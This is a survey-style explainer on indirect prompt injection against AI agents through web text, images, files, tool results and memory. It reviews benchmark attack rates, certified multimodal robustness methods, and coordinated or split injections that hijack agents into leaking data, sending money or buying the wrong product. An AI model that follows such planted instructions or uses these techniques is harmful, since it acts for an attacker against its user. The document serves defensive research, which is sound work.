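# Limiting an attacker's influence across the many inputs of an AI agent

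## What are an agent's input channels, and who can alter them?

An AI agent is a program that gives a large language model a task and the tools to carry it out, such as a web browser, a file reader or a payment service. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model decides which tools to use and in what order. As it works, the agent reads a lot of material that its user didn't write and may never see, including web pages, photographs, attachments and the output of other programs. Strangers write much of this material, and an attacker can shape it so that agents that read it act for the attacker instead of their users. One attacker often controls several pieces at once. Researchers study how much an attacker can change, how far those changes can move the agent's actions, and whether either can be reliably limited.

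### The agent loop

Agents work in a loop of observing, deciding and calling a tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version inside Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The program around the model puts its own instructions and the user's request into a prompt and sends that to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the program executes it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no further request. One turn can include hundreds of calls, and when the user writes again, the earlier messages and tool calls go back into the prompt too.

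Appending a tool's output to the sequence that holds the user's request is the step that matters most for security, because the output can then affect every later decision the model makes. Tool outputs usually enter the sequence without any explicit mark of how far to trust them (Chu, 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*).

An input channel is a route by which outside content reaches the agent. Five recur in the research: the text of web pages, images (photographs on a page, or a screenshot of the whole page), files, tool results, and memory. These channels overlap, since a browser agent fetches pages with a tool and a page can embed a file. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, counts every web page, embedded document, advertisement and dynamically loaded script as a possible route into a browser agent. *Lack of isolation in agentic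 browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), an analysis by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how an agent's tools move data from one trust zone to another when they fetch a page, read a file, look up the browsing history or send a web request, often along paths that the designers did not intend.

Memory differs from the other channels because an outsider seldom writes to it directly. Chu's survey divides memory into the current conversation, notes kept for one session, a long-term store, and learned habits of tool use. The agent itself fills the long-term store, partly from what it has read, so an outsider's text can reappear weeks later in an unrelated session.

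### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection means placing text or images in content an agent will read so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full statement of the idea. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application that retrieves outside material blurs the line between data and instructions, and they compared processing such material to running arbitrary code. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat service, code-completion engines, and their own test applications.

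"Not What You've Signed Up For" (2023) already covered most of the channels through which an attacker can reach today's agents. An attacker could leave text on a public page for a search to retrieve, send it by email, poison files that a model would later consult, or hide it in an image. Bing's sidebar even read text on a page that human visitors could not see. The paper also described how an injection could copy itself into memory and so outlast the session.

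Later attacks on deployed products support this. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) analyses six public cases. In one, an issue posted to a public GitHub repository led an agent to publish material from private repositories. In another, the attack came through a single spreadsheet cell, and in a third, through a PDF with setup instructions. A document about Albert Einstein caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to store an instruction in its memory that influenced later conversations.

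Whether a sentence counts as an injection depends on what the user asked for as well as on the sentence's wording, so a defence that looks only at the sentence lacks information it needs. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document containing a request to send a finished report to some address. If the user asked for a summary, the agent should report that sentence and not act on it, but if the user asked the agent to follow the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate command.

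### Who is trusted

Most studies divide an agent's environment into trusted and untrusted parts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, trusts the user, the model, the software that runs the tool calls, and any defences the operator has installed. It does not trust the content that tools return, because anyone may have written it and the agent cannot tell who did from the text alone. The attacker can write to at least one place that the agent will read and can see whether an attempt succeeded, but has no access to the model's internals and does not know the user's exact request or which defence is running. The attacker wants the agent either to make a tool call that the user never asked for or to make a requested call with the attacker's values in it.

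That is a fairly weak attacker by the standards of computer security, and other studies assume one with more knowledge, up to full access to the model. Content from trusted sources can also be unsafe. Chang and colleagues treat trust as a label that the system's policy puts on a source, and the same email may come from a trusted colleague or an untrusted outsider. In one of their six cases, the user had installed a package of agent instructions as a trusted resource, and the package contained further instructions hidden in invisible characters.

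A shopping agent will illustrate this division throughout. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a cordless drill that costs no more than $120, comes with two batteries and has a two-year warranty. The agent opens one seller's listing on a marketplace, reads the description, checks the photo for the batteries, and finds the warranty terms in the attached manual. It then calls a price-lookup tool, run by an independent service, that returns several shops' prices for the same model. Finally, it places the order or reports that the drill does not qualify.

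| What the agent reads | Channel | What the seller can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Page text | Every word |
| Product photo | Image | Every pixel of the photo |
| Manual | File | Every page |
| Price-lookup result | Tool result | The seller's own price, one number among several |

So one seller has complete control over three inputs and slight control over the fourth. The seller cannot alter the user's request, the model, the agent's software, the marketplace's own buttons and layout, or other sellers' listings and prices. If the agent keeps notes for future purchases, a note it writes after reading this listing may also carry the seller's words into its memory.

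### Two meanings of "slightly"

The seller controls only a small part of what the agent reads. Saying that such an attacker can "slightly alter" the agent's inputs is ambiguous, because the phrase has two quite different meanings in the literature.

In research on image recognition it usually refers to a numerical limit. The attacker replaces an image $x$ with $x'$, and no pixel value may move by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$:

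$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

A change limited in this way by some measure of size is called a perturbation. The attacker may change every pixel, but each only slightly, and if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a person sees no difference.

For agents, changing the input "slightly" more often means changing a small share of it. We can divide everything the agent reads into pieces $c_1, \dots, c_n$. The attacker controls a few of these pieces and can replace them with anything, however different from the original, but cannot change the rest.

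The two limits, on how much of the input an attacker can change and how far they can change it, can apply together. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents 200 attack tasks on simulated shopping, classified-advertisement and forum sites, where the attacker is an ordinary user who can edit only their own content. In the image version, the attacker may shift each pixel value by at most 16 steps out of 256, in one picture that fills about 5% of the page. Agents still carried out the attacker's goal at rates of up to 67%. In the text version, the attacker adds one piece of text to their own listing and chooses the wording freely, so the change is small only in its share of the page.

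Many attacks on agents resemble the text version because of how language and websites work. Words have no natural scale of small change. Swapping "two-year" for "no" in a warranty clause alters a handful of characters and reverses the meaning. Some researchers count altered words, but a seller who owns the whole description need not keep to any count. The seller is limited instead by the marketplace's permission system, which controls who may edit what. A change also need not be small to be hidden from people, since white text on a white background can run to any length. Ma and colleagues do impose a stealth rule on their attacker, but it also restricts location, allowing changes to the injected passage and none to the surrounding content.

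An influence budget is a stated upper limit on what an attacker can change, or on how far the changes can affect what the agent does. The budget has to state its unit, because the unit determines what is limited. A budget of 16 brightness steps per pixel does not constrain a seller who replaces the whole photo, and a budget of "one listing" does not limit what the listing contains.

### Measuring attacks with AgentDojo

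The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Many of the published figures come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *AgentDojo* simulates an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has working tools and stored data, with placeholders in that data for an attacker's text. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

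The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. Banking has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 test cases, and the four settings together have 629. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, reports 949 for version 1.2.1, with the whole increase in the workspace setting. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's goal did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an effective injection might hijack the judge too.

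In 2024, GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of the cases. The rate in the Slack setting was 92%. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this may be because attackers there control a large fraction of what the tools return. If they are right, an attacker's share of the input matters even when no numerical limit applies.

Newer models often have attack success rates at or near zero on the original cases, but these rates can overstate how safe the models are. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but the agent had often put off financial actions that the request left vague, so part of its apparent safety was inaction. The rate also depends on the attack. Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. It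 stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks, but when the attacker could revise the text after each failure, 28% got through. Chang and colleagues took 40 workspace cases on which attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had never succeeded and generated a variant of each. In these variants, the injected text stays on the user's topic, takes effect only under a stated condition, and changes the content of an action without adding a new one. The attack success rate rose to 17.5% (7 of 40).

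An attack's success also depends on the channel it comes through. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran 13 models on AgentDojo and put the same text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, which tells the model what the tool is for. Gemini-3-Flash followed the attacker in 8.8% of runs when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rate was 54.9% with the output and 6.8% with the description. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 swapped rank between the two channels. Gaps this wide were the exception, and for the median model, testing outputs alone understated the worse of the two rates by only 1.4 percentage points. Still, each success rate applies to a particular model, channel and attack, so a low rate on one channel is weak evidence about another. Tool descriptions are also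 hard to place in the usual threat model, because they look like part of the trusted software but may come from an outside provider.

### From the inputs to the purchase

AgentDojo's attacker goals are mostly actions that the user never requested. The drill seller's simplest aim is to have the agent buy the seller's drill even though it fails the user's conditions. The user did ask the agent to buy a drill, so only its judgement about which one to buy is wrong. Debenedetti and colleagues anticipated this problem with the example of a hotel listing that makes the agent recommend that hotel every time. Removing tools the agent does not need would not help, because the attack requires no extra tool.

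The seller can also split an attack across several inputs. Chang and colleagues describe a case in which two web pages each supplied part of an attack on Devin, a coding agent, and neither part was enough alone. They warn that a defence that checks each input separately may miss an attack whose meaning emerges only when the agent combines them. Most of the benchmarks they examined put the whole attack in one place, so low scores on those benchmarks are weak evidence about split attacks.

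A cautious operator could scan the description for suspicious instructions, use an image model that resists small pixel changes, open the manual in a separate process, and take prices only from a reputable service. Each of these is a per-channel defence, meaning it protects only one input. The user needs assurance that the agent will not buy a drill that breaks the conditions or send money to someone else, whatever the seller puts in the description, photo and manual combined. A promise of this kind, with its assumptions listed, is a whole-agent guarantee. Some researchers pursue it with joint limits on several inputs, others with labels that follow untrusted data through the system. The central question is whether protections for separate inputs can be combined to provide such a guarantee.

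## How is a limit stated and certified when several inputs can change at once?

Most of the exact results on joint limits concern classifiers, which are models that pick one label from a fixed list. For example, a classifier might name a speaker's emotion from the images and sound of a video clip. Researchers call each type of input, such as images, sound or text, a modality, so the drill seller's photo and description would count as two. An agent does much more than pick a label, but the classifier results show what a joint limit looks like and what certifying one requires.

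### A limit and a certificate for one input

If no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can choose any image within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original, which is the set of all images within that distance of it. Another common distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Limiting it permits a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to many. Researchers can also limit the number of altered elements, so that the attacker picks at most $r$ pixels or words and changes them to anything.

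A certificate proves that the label stays the same for every permitted replacement, including those that no attacker has tried. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtained certificates for a count of altered pixels. Randomized ablation hides all but a few randomly chosen pixels, has a classifier label what remains, repeats this many times and takes a vote. An altered pixel cannot affect a sample from which it is missing. If the image has $d$ pixels, each sample keeps $k$ of them and the attacker alters $\rho$, the share of samples that contain an altered pixel is

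$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

No label's share of the vote can move by more than $\Delta$, so a label with more than $0.5 + \Delta$ of the vote keeps its majority.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Levine and Feizi kept 45 pixels per sample and still labelled about 97% of unaltered images correctly. If an attacker alters eight pixels, about 38% of the samples will include at least one of them, so the correct digit needs about 88% of the vote to be certified. More than half of the test images reached that share. With twelve altered pixels, more than half of the samples would be affected, and even a unanimous vote could not be certified. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the median certificate covered 16 pixels.

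### Separate and shared allowances

When an attacker can change two inputs, the limit has to settle how the two allowances relate. A separate allowance gives each input its own maximum, and the attacker may use both in full. A shared allowance caps the total, and the attacker decides how to divide it. Suppose the drill seller could alter only a few words of the description and a few small patches of the photo:

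| Words altered | Patches altered | Separate: 2 words and 2 patches | Shared: 2 in total | Shared: 4 in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 2 | 2 | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| 3 | 1 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| 0 | 4 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |

A shared allowance of four permits every attack that the separate allowance does, plus attacks that concentrate on one input. Those extra attacks matter most when one input is weaker than the other. Similarly, for distances, separate radii of 3 and 4 permit a combined Euclidean change of up to $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, while a shared radius of 5 also lets the attacker change one input by the full 5.

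A single limit shared across inputs needs a common unit, and there is no obvious way to convert between words and patches. Separate limits avoid this problem. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) defines attacks this way, with a limit $\varepsilon_i$ for each modality $i$.

An older version of the problem concerns two kinds of change to the same image, such as pixel noise and a slight rotation. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared an attacker who picks the more damaging kind for each image with an "affine" attacker who mixes them. The affine attacker's limit is stated in fractions, so using 30% of the permitted noise leaves 70% of the permitted rotation. They proved that, in a simple statistical model, mixing noise and rotation can do more harm than using either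 alone, even against a linear classifier. Mixing two kinds of pixel noise gives no advantage against linear classifiers.

Tramèr and Boneh also warned that defenses against individual kinds of change may not protect against all of them when combined. If one classifier resists noise and another resists rotation, a system that combines them may resist neither. For some pairs of changes in their model, robustness to one makes a classifier vulnerable to the other. On MNIST, a network they trained against three kinds of noise at once kept only about 50% accuracy under attack.

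### MMCert: a count for each modality

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, extended randomized ablation to several modalities with separate allowances. They present it as the first certified defence for multimodal models. It works as follows:

1. Divide each modality into elements, such as pixels or frames. Modality $i$ has $n_i$ elements, and the attacker may alter any $r_i$ of them.
2. Draw $k_i$ elements at random from each modality and discard the rest.
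3. Have the model label this subsample, repeat with fresh draws, and output the label with the most votes.
4. Calculate the chance $q$ that a subsample avoids every altered element in every modality, and check whether the winner's lead could survive the loss of all the other subsamples.

The draws are independent, so the chances for the separate modalities multiply:

$$q = \prod_i \frac{\binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i}}{\binom{n_i}{k_i}}$$

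In the worst case, the attacker turns every affected subsample from a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. The winner's lead must therefore be at least $2(1-q)$, apart from a tiny rounding correction. Slightly different formulas cover attackers who add or delete elements.

One of the two test datasets, RAVDESS, contains clips of 24 people speaking with various emotions, and the model has to choose among seven emotions for each clip. A clip has 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames, and each subsample that Wang and colleagues drew contained 5 image frames and 1,000 audio frames. Suppose the attacker alters eight frames of each kind. The image draw avoids all the altered frames with probability 0.675 and the audio draw with probability 0.904, so a subsample is clean with probability $0.675 \times 0.904 \approx 0.61$. The attacker could change the votes from the other 39%, so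 if only two labels receive votes, the winner needs about 89% of them to be guaranteed to stay ahead.

The same arithmetic shows that certifying a clip against changes to each input separately does not certify it against changes to both at once. The winning label would need about 82% of the vote for certification against eight altered image frames alone, and about 60% against eight altered audio frames alone. A clip whose winning label has 85% would be certified against either attack but not against both together. A successful joint attack may not exist, but this method can't rule one out.

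For comparison, Wang and colleagues adapted randomized ablation by merging all image and audio frames into one list and drawing 3,000 from it. The table combines their reported results with the probabilities that their settings imply:

| Method | Frames altered (image, audio) | Chance of a clean subsample | Vote share needed | Clips certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMCert | 8, 8 | 0.61 | 89% | Over 40% |
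| Randomized ablation | 8, 8 | 0.54 | 96% | 0% |
| MMCert | 10, 10 | 0.54 | 96% | 0% |

MMCert does better than the ablation method because it can sample audio and image frames at different rates. The ablation method samples from a merged list with far more audio frames than image frames, so it needs about 3,000 audio frames to get about four image frames. Each additional frame makes the sample more likely to include an altered one.

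The two zeros partly reflect the number of votes. Wang and colleagues took 100 subsamples per clip and required 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100 agree, that establishes only that the winner's true share is above roughly 93%, short of the required 96%. More subsamples would raise the 93% figure, and Wang and colleagues found that MMCert certifies more clips as the number of subsamples grows.

Ablation's certificate is a shared allowance. It depends only on the total number of altered frames, so a certificate for eight altered frames in each input would cover any other division of the 16. MMCert's certificate would cover only eight in each. If the attacker put all 16 alterations into the image frames, MMCert's chance of a clean subsample would fall to 0.44, and no vote could certify the clip.

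The other dataset, KITTI Road, pairs street photographs with depth images of the same size, and the model marks which pixels show road. MMCert outperformed ablation on this dataset at every combination of limits tested. Wang and colleagues advise drawing fewer elements from whichever modality the attacker can alter more, as long as this does not reduce accuracy when there is no attack.

### Joint certificates for text and images

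MMCert limits the number of changed elements in each modality, which suits an attacker who replaces a few frames completely but not one who changes every pixel slightly. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu et al., 2026) certifies a pair of limits in different units: up to $d$ altered text tokens (words or parts of words) and a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$ for the image. The method keeps the whole input and adds noise by shifting every pixel by a random amount and replacing some tokens at random. It then measures how often the classifier gives each label. A small change by the attacker barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change those frequencies only by a limited amount.

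Delattre and colleagues prove that the worst case for text and images together does not, in general, split into a worst case for each. An attack may stay within the separate certified limits for text and images and still fall outside what a joint certificate can guarantee. They instead calculate the joint worst case directly by solving an equation with one unknown. By contrast, the budgets of differential privacy, a framework for limiting what an output reveals about any one person, do add up across parts under stated conditions.

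One test of the method used a safety filter and 400 internet memes, each with a harmless picture and a harmless caption that are hateful in combination. The attacker appends tokens to the caption and adjusts the picture so that the filter passes the meme. On the 100 memes for which at least one method produced a usable certificate, smoothing only the image gave an average radius of 3.99 but no protection for text, while smoothing only the text covered 3.26 appended tokens but gave no protection for images. The joint method certified a radius of 3.76 alongside one appended token, and its average token limit was 3.07. Protecting both inputs therefore lowered each limit only slightly in this setting.

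The limits remain small, however. With a radius of 0.5 and three appended tokens, the method certified 38% of the memes, and with five or more tokens it certified almost none. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the caption, the average limit fell from 1.02 tokens for text alone to 0.33 for the joint method. Changing a single word can reverse the filter's verdict, as when "love" becomes "hate" in a meme captioned "Look how many people love you". The certificates also guarantee only that the filter keeps flagging an unsafe meme, and place no limit on false alarms.

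MMCert's approach does badly on these memes. When Delattre and colleagues kept a random half of the text and half of the image, the filter flagged 12% of the subsamples on average, and none of 100 memes qualified for a certificate. A hateful meaning may depend on one word and one part of the picture, and only a quarter of the subsamples keep both. The comparison is imperfect, because the joint method treats a meme as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies are flagged, and the subsampling method evidently faced a much higher threshold. But a lower threshold would not have helped much, because a single altered element appears in half of the subsamples. An attacker could therefore remove far more than the 12% of votes that flagged the average meme.

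Cases like these memes seem to be uncommon. In a broader collection of 1,680 unsafe image-and-text requests, only 7.5% combined parts that were each harmless on their own. Subsampling also loses less in emotion recognition, where many frames carry the same evidence. Much of what the drill buyer needs to know is more like the memes, because a warranty exclusion may appear in a single sentence of the manual, which subsampling could drop.

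### When a model relies on one input

A joint limit can conceal a large difference between inputs. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, studied classifiers that process two modalities separately and then add up the evidence. They use a shared allowance, the Euclidean distance across both inputs together, and prove that the classifier withstands any change smaller than

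$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}$$

Here $L$ is the correct label's lead over the closest competing label. The sensitivity $s_i$ is the weight the model gives to modality $i$ multiplied by how sharply that modality's evidence can change with its input.

With a lead of 10 and sensitivities of 3 and 4, the guaranteed radius is 2. If the sensitivities are 12 and 1, the radius is 0.830, and making the second input completely insensitive raises it only to 0.833, because the radius depends almost entirely on the more sensitive input. Models often have uneven sensitivities like these because, during training, they give more weight to whichever modality is easiest to learn from and learn less from the others.

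Yang and colleagues measured the effect on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips that the model classifies from pictures and sound. With ordinary training, accuracy was 64.3%. An attack on the pictures reduced it to 61.6%, while an attack of the same Euclidean size on the sound reduced it to 11.0%. Removing the sound left accuracy at 23.0%, so attacking the input this model relied on more did greater damage than removing it. Their training method, which strengthens the less-used modality and rebalances the weights, raised accuracy under the sound attack to 32.7%, or 46.4% when combined with training on attacked examples. Changes of equal Euclidean size in sound and pictures may not be equally noticeable to people, so the comparison is a better measure of the model's sensitivity than of an attacker's effort.

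Having more inputs does not alone solve this problem. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) found that an attack on one input of a three-modality model could make it fail even when the other two held enough information for the right answer. Which input is weakest may also depend on the attacker's aim. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that several vision-language models rely on text more than images, and other evidence that images can get harmful requests past safety training that resists the same requests in text. If the shopping agent relies mostly on the description, a certificate for the photo gives the buyer very little protection.

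### From labels to agents

All these certificates depend on counting votes for labels, but a language model writes text. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, point out that if every distinct response counts as its own label, the number of labels grows exponentially with the length of the response, and the votes are spread across too many labels. They have a second model sort the responses into groups, which can be harmful and harmless answers, a robot's fixed commands, or answers with the same meaning. For two groups, they prove that the certificate still holds when the sorting model makes mistakes, as long as its error rate is below one half. The proof covers changes to the image and assumes that the text stays fixed.

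Sorting could work for a single decision, such as whether to place an order, but an agent makes many decisions in sequence. A certificate covers one response to one input, and each tool call adds new material to the next input, some of it possibly the attacker's. Computing time also adds up. Delattre and colleagues needed about 500 seconds per input on a high-end processor to calculate the full range of joint limits, mostly because the method runs the filter on 10,000 noisy copies. At that rate, a hundred decisions would take almost 14 hours. They also describe a faster version that takes about 44 seconds but certifies smaller limits.

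Researchers have not agreed on how to measure a change to text either. *CluCERT* (2025) counts altered words. Delattre and colleagues mainly count tokens added at the end. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) counts changes only among the tokens it classes as carrying meaning, and assumes the attacker cannot touch the rest. A limit of three therefore describes a different attacker in each case. None of these limits helps the buyer against the drill seller, because the seller's description never had an honest original to measure changes from.

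Jain and colleagues conclude that certification suits the individual components that perceive images or sound. They say that it is still difficult to certify the whole process, including how a model combines its inputs, generates text and follows instructions, and that current guarantees don't cover most attacks that take control of a model's behaviour. Some newer work still certifies only components. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026), for example, certifies the features that an encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into numbers, passes to the rest of the system. For a shopping agent, such a certificate would cover how the agent encodes the drill photo, but not which drill it orders.

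## Do small changes to several inputs do more together than apart?

Certifying a model against changes to two inputs at once takes a larger margin than certifying it against changes to each alone. This is a result about proofs, and experiments are needed to show whether real attackers gain from a second input. In principle they can't do worse, because an attacker who may change two inputs can always leave one of them alone. Their gain can be measured against the better of the two single-input attacks or against the sum of the two effects. A joint attack that exceeds the sum is more worrying for defenders, because tests of one input at a time would not predict it.

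### Models that read a picture and a sentence

Early experiments used models that take a picture and a sentence together. In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) gave the attacker full access to the model and let it change each pixel by up to 2 steps out of 255 and one token of the text. One task was to judge whether a picture supports a sentence. Changing only the picture made the model ALBEF answer wrongly in 77.3% of cases. Changing both inputs gave a rate of 70.6% without coordination and 79.3% with a coordinated method called Co-Attack. A second model, TCL, showed the same pattern, with rates of 72.5%, 66.5% and 76.4%.

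The uncoordinated attack did worse because the two changes partly cancelled. The model turns its inputs into a vector (a list of numbers), and each change pushes that vector in some direction. If the pushes have lengths $a$ and $b$ and the angle between them is $\beta$, their combined length is

$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\cos\beta}$$

Two pushes of length 3 and 4 add up to 7 when they point the same way, 5 when they are at right angles, and 1 when they are opposed, which is less than either alone. Zhang and Yi's team measured the angles between such pushes and found that they ranged from 0 to 180 degrees without coordination, but were mostly below 90 degrees with it.

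Such severe cancellation was unusual. In most of the other tests, even uncoordinated changes to both inputs did more damage than changing either one alone. The largest gains came with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the attack kept the right captions out of the model's ten best matches. Changing only the text succeeded 6.3% of the time and changing only the picture succeeded 42.2% of the time, which adds up to 48.5%. Uncoordinated changes to both reached 52.9%, and Co-Attack reached 74.9%, well above that sum. For the single best match, though, Co-Attack's 73.8% fell just short of the sum of the separate rates, 75.8%. Whether the combined effect exceeds the sum can therefore depend on how strictly one defines success.

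Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *VLATTACK*, studied attackers who can examine a public model but not the customised version they want to fool. Their method tries changing the picture first, then the text, and changes both only if neither works. On questions about pictures, it fooled the OFA model in 78.8% of cases, compared with 54.1% for the picture alone and 10.2% for the text alone. The 78.8% includes cases where changing one input was enough, so it is not a success rate for joint changes. But the single-input rates add up to only 64.3%, so if those runs were equally thorough, at least 14% of all cases needed both changes. The combined rate exceeded the sum in five of the 13 pairings of model and dataset tested, while in the other eight, changes to a single input could account for every success.

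Their results also show that changing a second input does not make up for a weaker method. The picture-only part of VLAttack beat Co-Attack, which changes both inputs, in all 13 pairings. Co-Attack was at a disadvantage in this setting because its designers assumed full access to the model. Still, the success rate of a two-input attack depends on the method as well as the number of inputs, so a weak joint attack is poor evidence that inputs do not interact.

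### Separating the effect of coordination

Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, tested a joint attack on pictures and text by removing its parts one at a time. The attacker wants the model to produce a particular sentence whatever the picture and question. The scores measure how close each answer's meaning was to that sentence, not how often the attack succeeded. LLaVA, an open model, averaged 0.42 without any attack, 0.69 with only the picture altered, 0.68 with only the text altered, 0.79 with both altered separately, and 0.87 with both altered jointly.

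Subtracting the unattacked score for each task gives the rise that each version of the attack caused:

| Task | Picture only | Text only | Sum of the two | Both, separately | Both, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Writing a caption | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| General questions | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Specific questions | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

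In three of the tasks, the joint attack raised similarity by less than the sum of the single attacks' effects. That comparison means little because the unattacked model already scored between 0.31 and 0.50 on those tasks, and adding the full sum would have taken the score past its maximum of 1. On general questions, the score had plenty of room to rise, and the two changes had almost no effect separately but a large one together. A tester who tried the picture and the text one at a time would have judged LLaVA fairly safe on these questions. These figures come from one model and one set of pictures, so Fang and colleagues' result shows that the effect can occur, but not how common it is.

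### Altering several inputs of an agent

*Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack called CrossInject on agents that combine pictures, typed commands and retrieved documents. The attack changes the picture's pixels within a fixed limit, plants an instruction in the retrieved material and adds text to the command. The attacker knows roughly what the agent is for but cannot see inside it. CrossInject's average success rates were at least 26.4% higher than those of earlier injection methods, which mostly targeted one type of input.

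CrossInject differs from those earlier methods in more than the number of inputs, so the gain does not measure what the extra inputs contributed. CrossInject also lets the attacker alter the command itself, so it assumes a stronger attacker than indirect prompt injection does. Experiments in which the attacker controls only content that the agent retrieves are more relevant to the drill seller's case.

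### Attacks split into pieces

In all the experiments so far, each altered input pushes the model towards the attacker's goal, with varying success. An attacker can instead split one instruction across several inputs, as in the attack on Devin. Chang and colleagues call an attack single-payload if one input specifies all of it, even if the agent takes many steps to carry it out. An attack is multi-payload if it needs complementary instructions or data from more than one input. The agent may encounter these pieces together or in successive interactions. If the first document points to a second, the second counts as another piece.

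Benchmarks rarely test split attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public competition with 41 scenarios, designed with the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies. Each scenario had a single designated place for the attacker's text. Of the nine benchmarks Chang and colleagues examined, only StepJack was designed around split attacks. They point out that adding split attacks to an existing benchmark usually means rebuilding its test cases or environment, whereas a tester can add encoded or disguised text by rewriting what is already there.

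The most detailed test so far is by Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*. They ran seven models as agents in three simulated settings: email, the code-sharing site GitHub, and Slack. Each setting had three ordinary user tasks. For each task, the attacker had nine goals, three each for leaking data, damaging someone's reputation and deleting data, which makes 27 pairs of task and goal per setting and 81 per model. The attacker controlled emails, repository content or Slack messages that the agent might retrieve, but not the user's request or the agent's instructions.

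The attack has three parts. Two are incomplete pieces of an instruction, each missing something the agent would need, such as the action or its target. The third is a cue to combine them that doesn't specify any action, target, tool or data. An automated process revises the wording after failed attempts, so the attacker has to run the target agent repeatedly, up to 129 times for each pair. This requires a much better-equipped attacker than one who posts a message and waits. The influence budget limits where the attacker can write, but not how much.

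Lee and colleagues first put all three parts in one retrieved text, spread through about 8,000 tokens of other material. For comparison, they gave an attacker who keeps the instruction whole the same automated revision but no added material. They then placed the two pieces in separate tool results, with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens of other material in total. The table shows attack success rates in per cent:

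| Model | Whole instruction | Pieces in one text | Separate tool results (8,000) | Separate tool results (16,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8 | 58.0 | 70.4 | 59.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9 | 65.4 | 55.6 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9 | 71.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 96.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0 | 91.4 | 37.0 | 44.4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5 | 72.8 | 33.3 | 51.9 |
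| Average | 32.8 | 61.4 | 40.7 | 47.6 |

The two right-hand columns are most relevant to agents with several input channels, because no single tool result contained both pieces. The attack worked on six of the seven models, with average success rates of 40.7% and 47.6% in the two columns. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 96.3% for Ministral. The success rate with both pieces in one text did not predict the rate with them apart. When the pieces were separated, the rate fell from 71.6% to 3.7% for Qwen but rose for Ministral.

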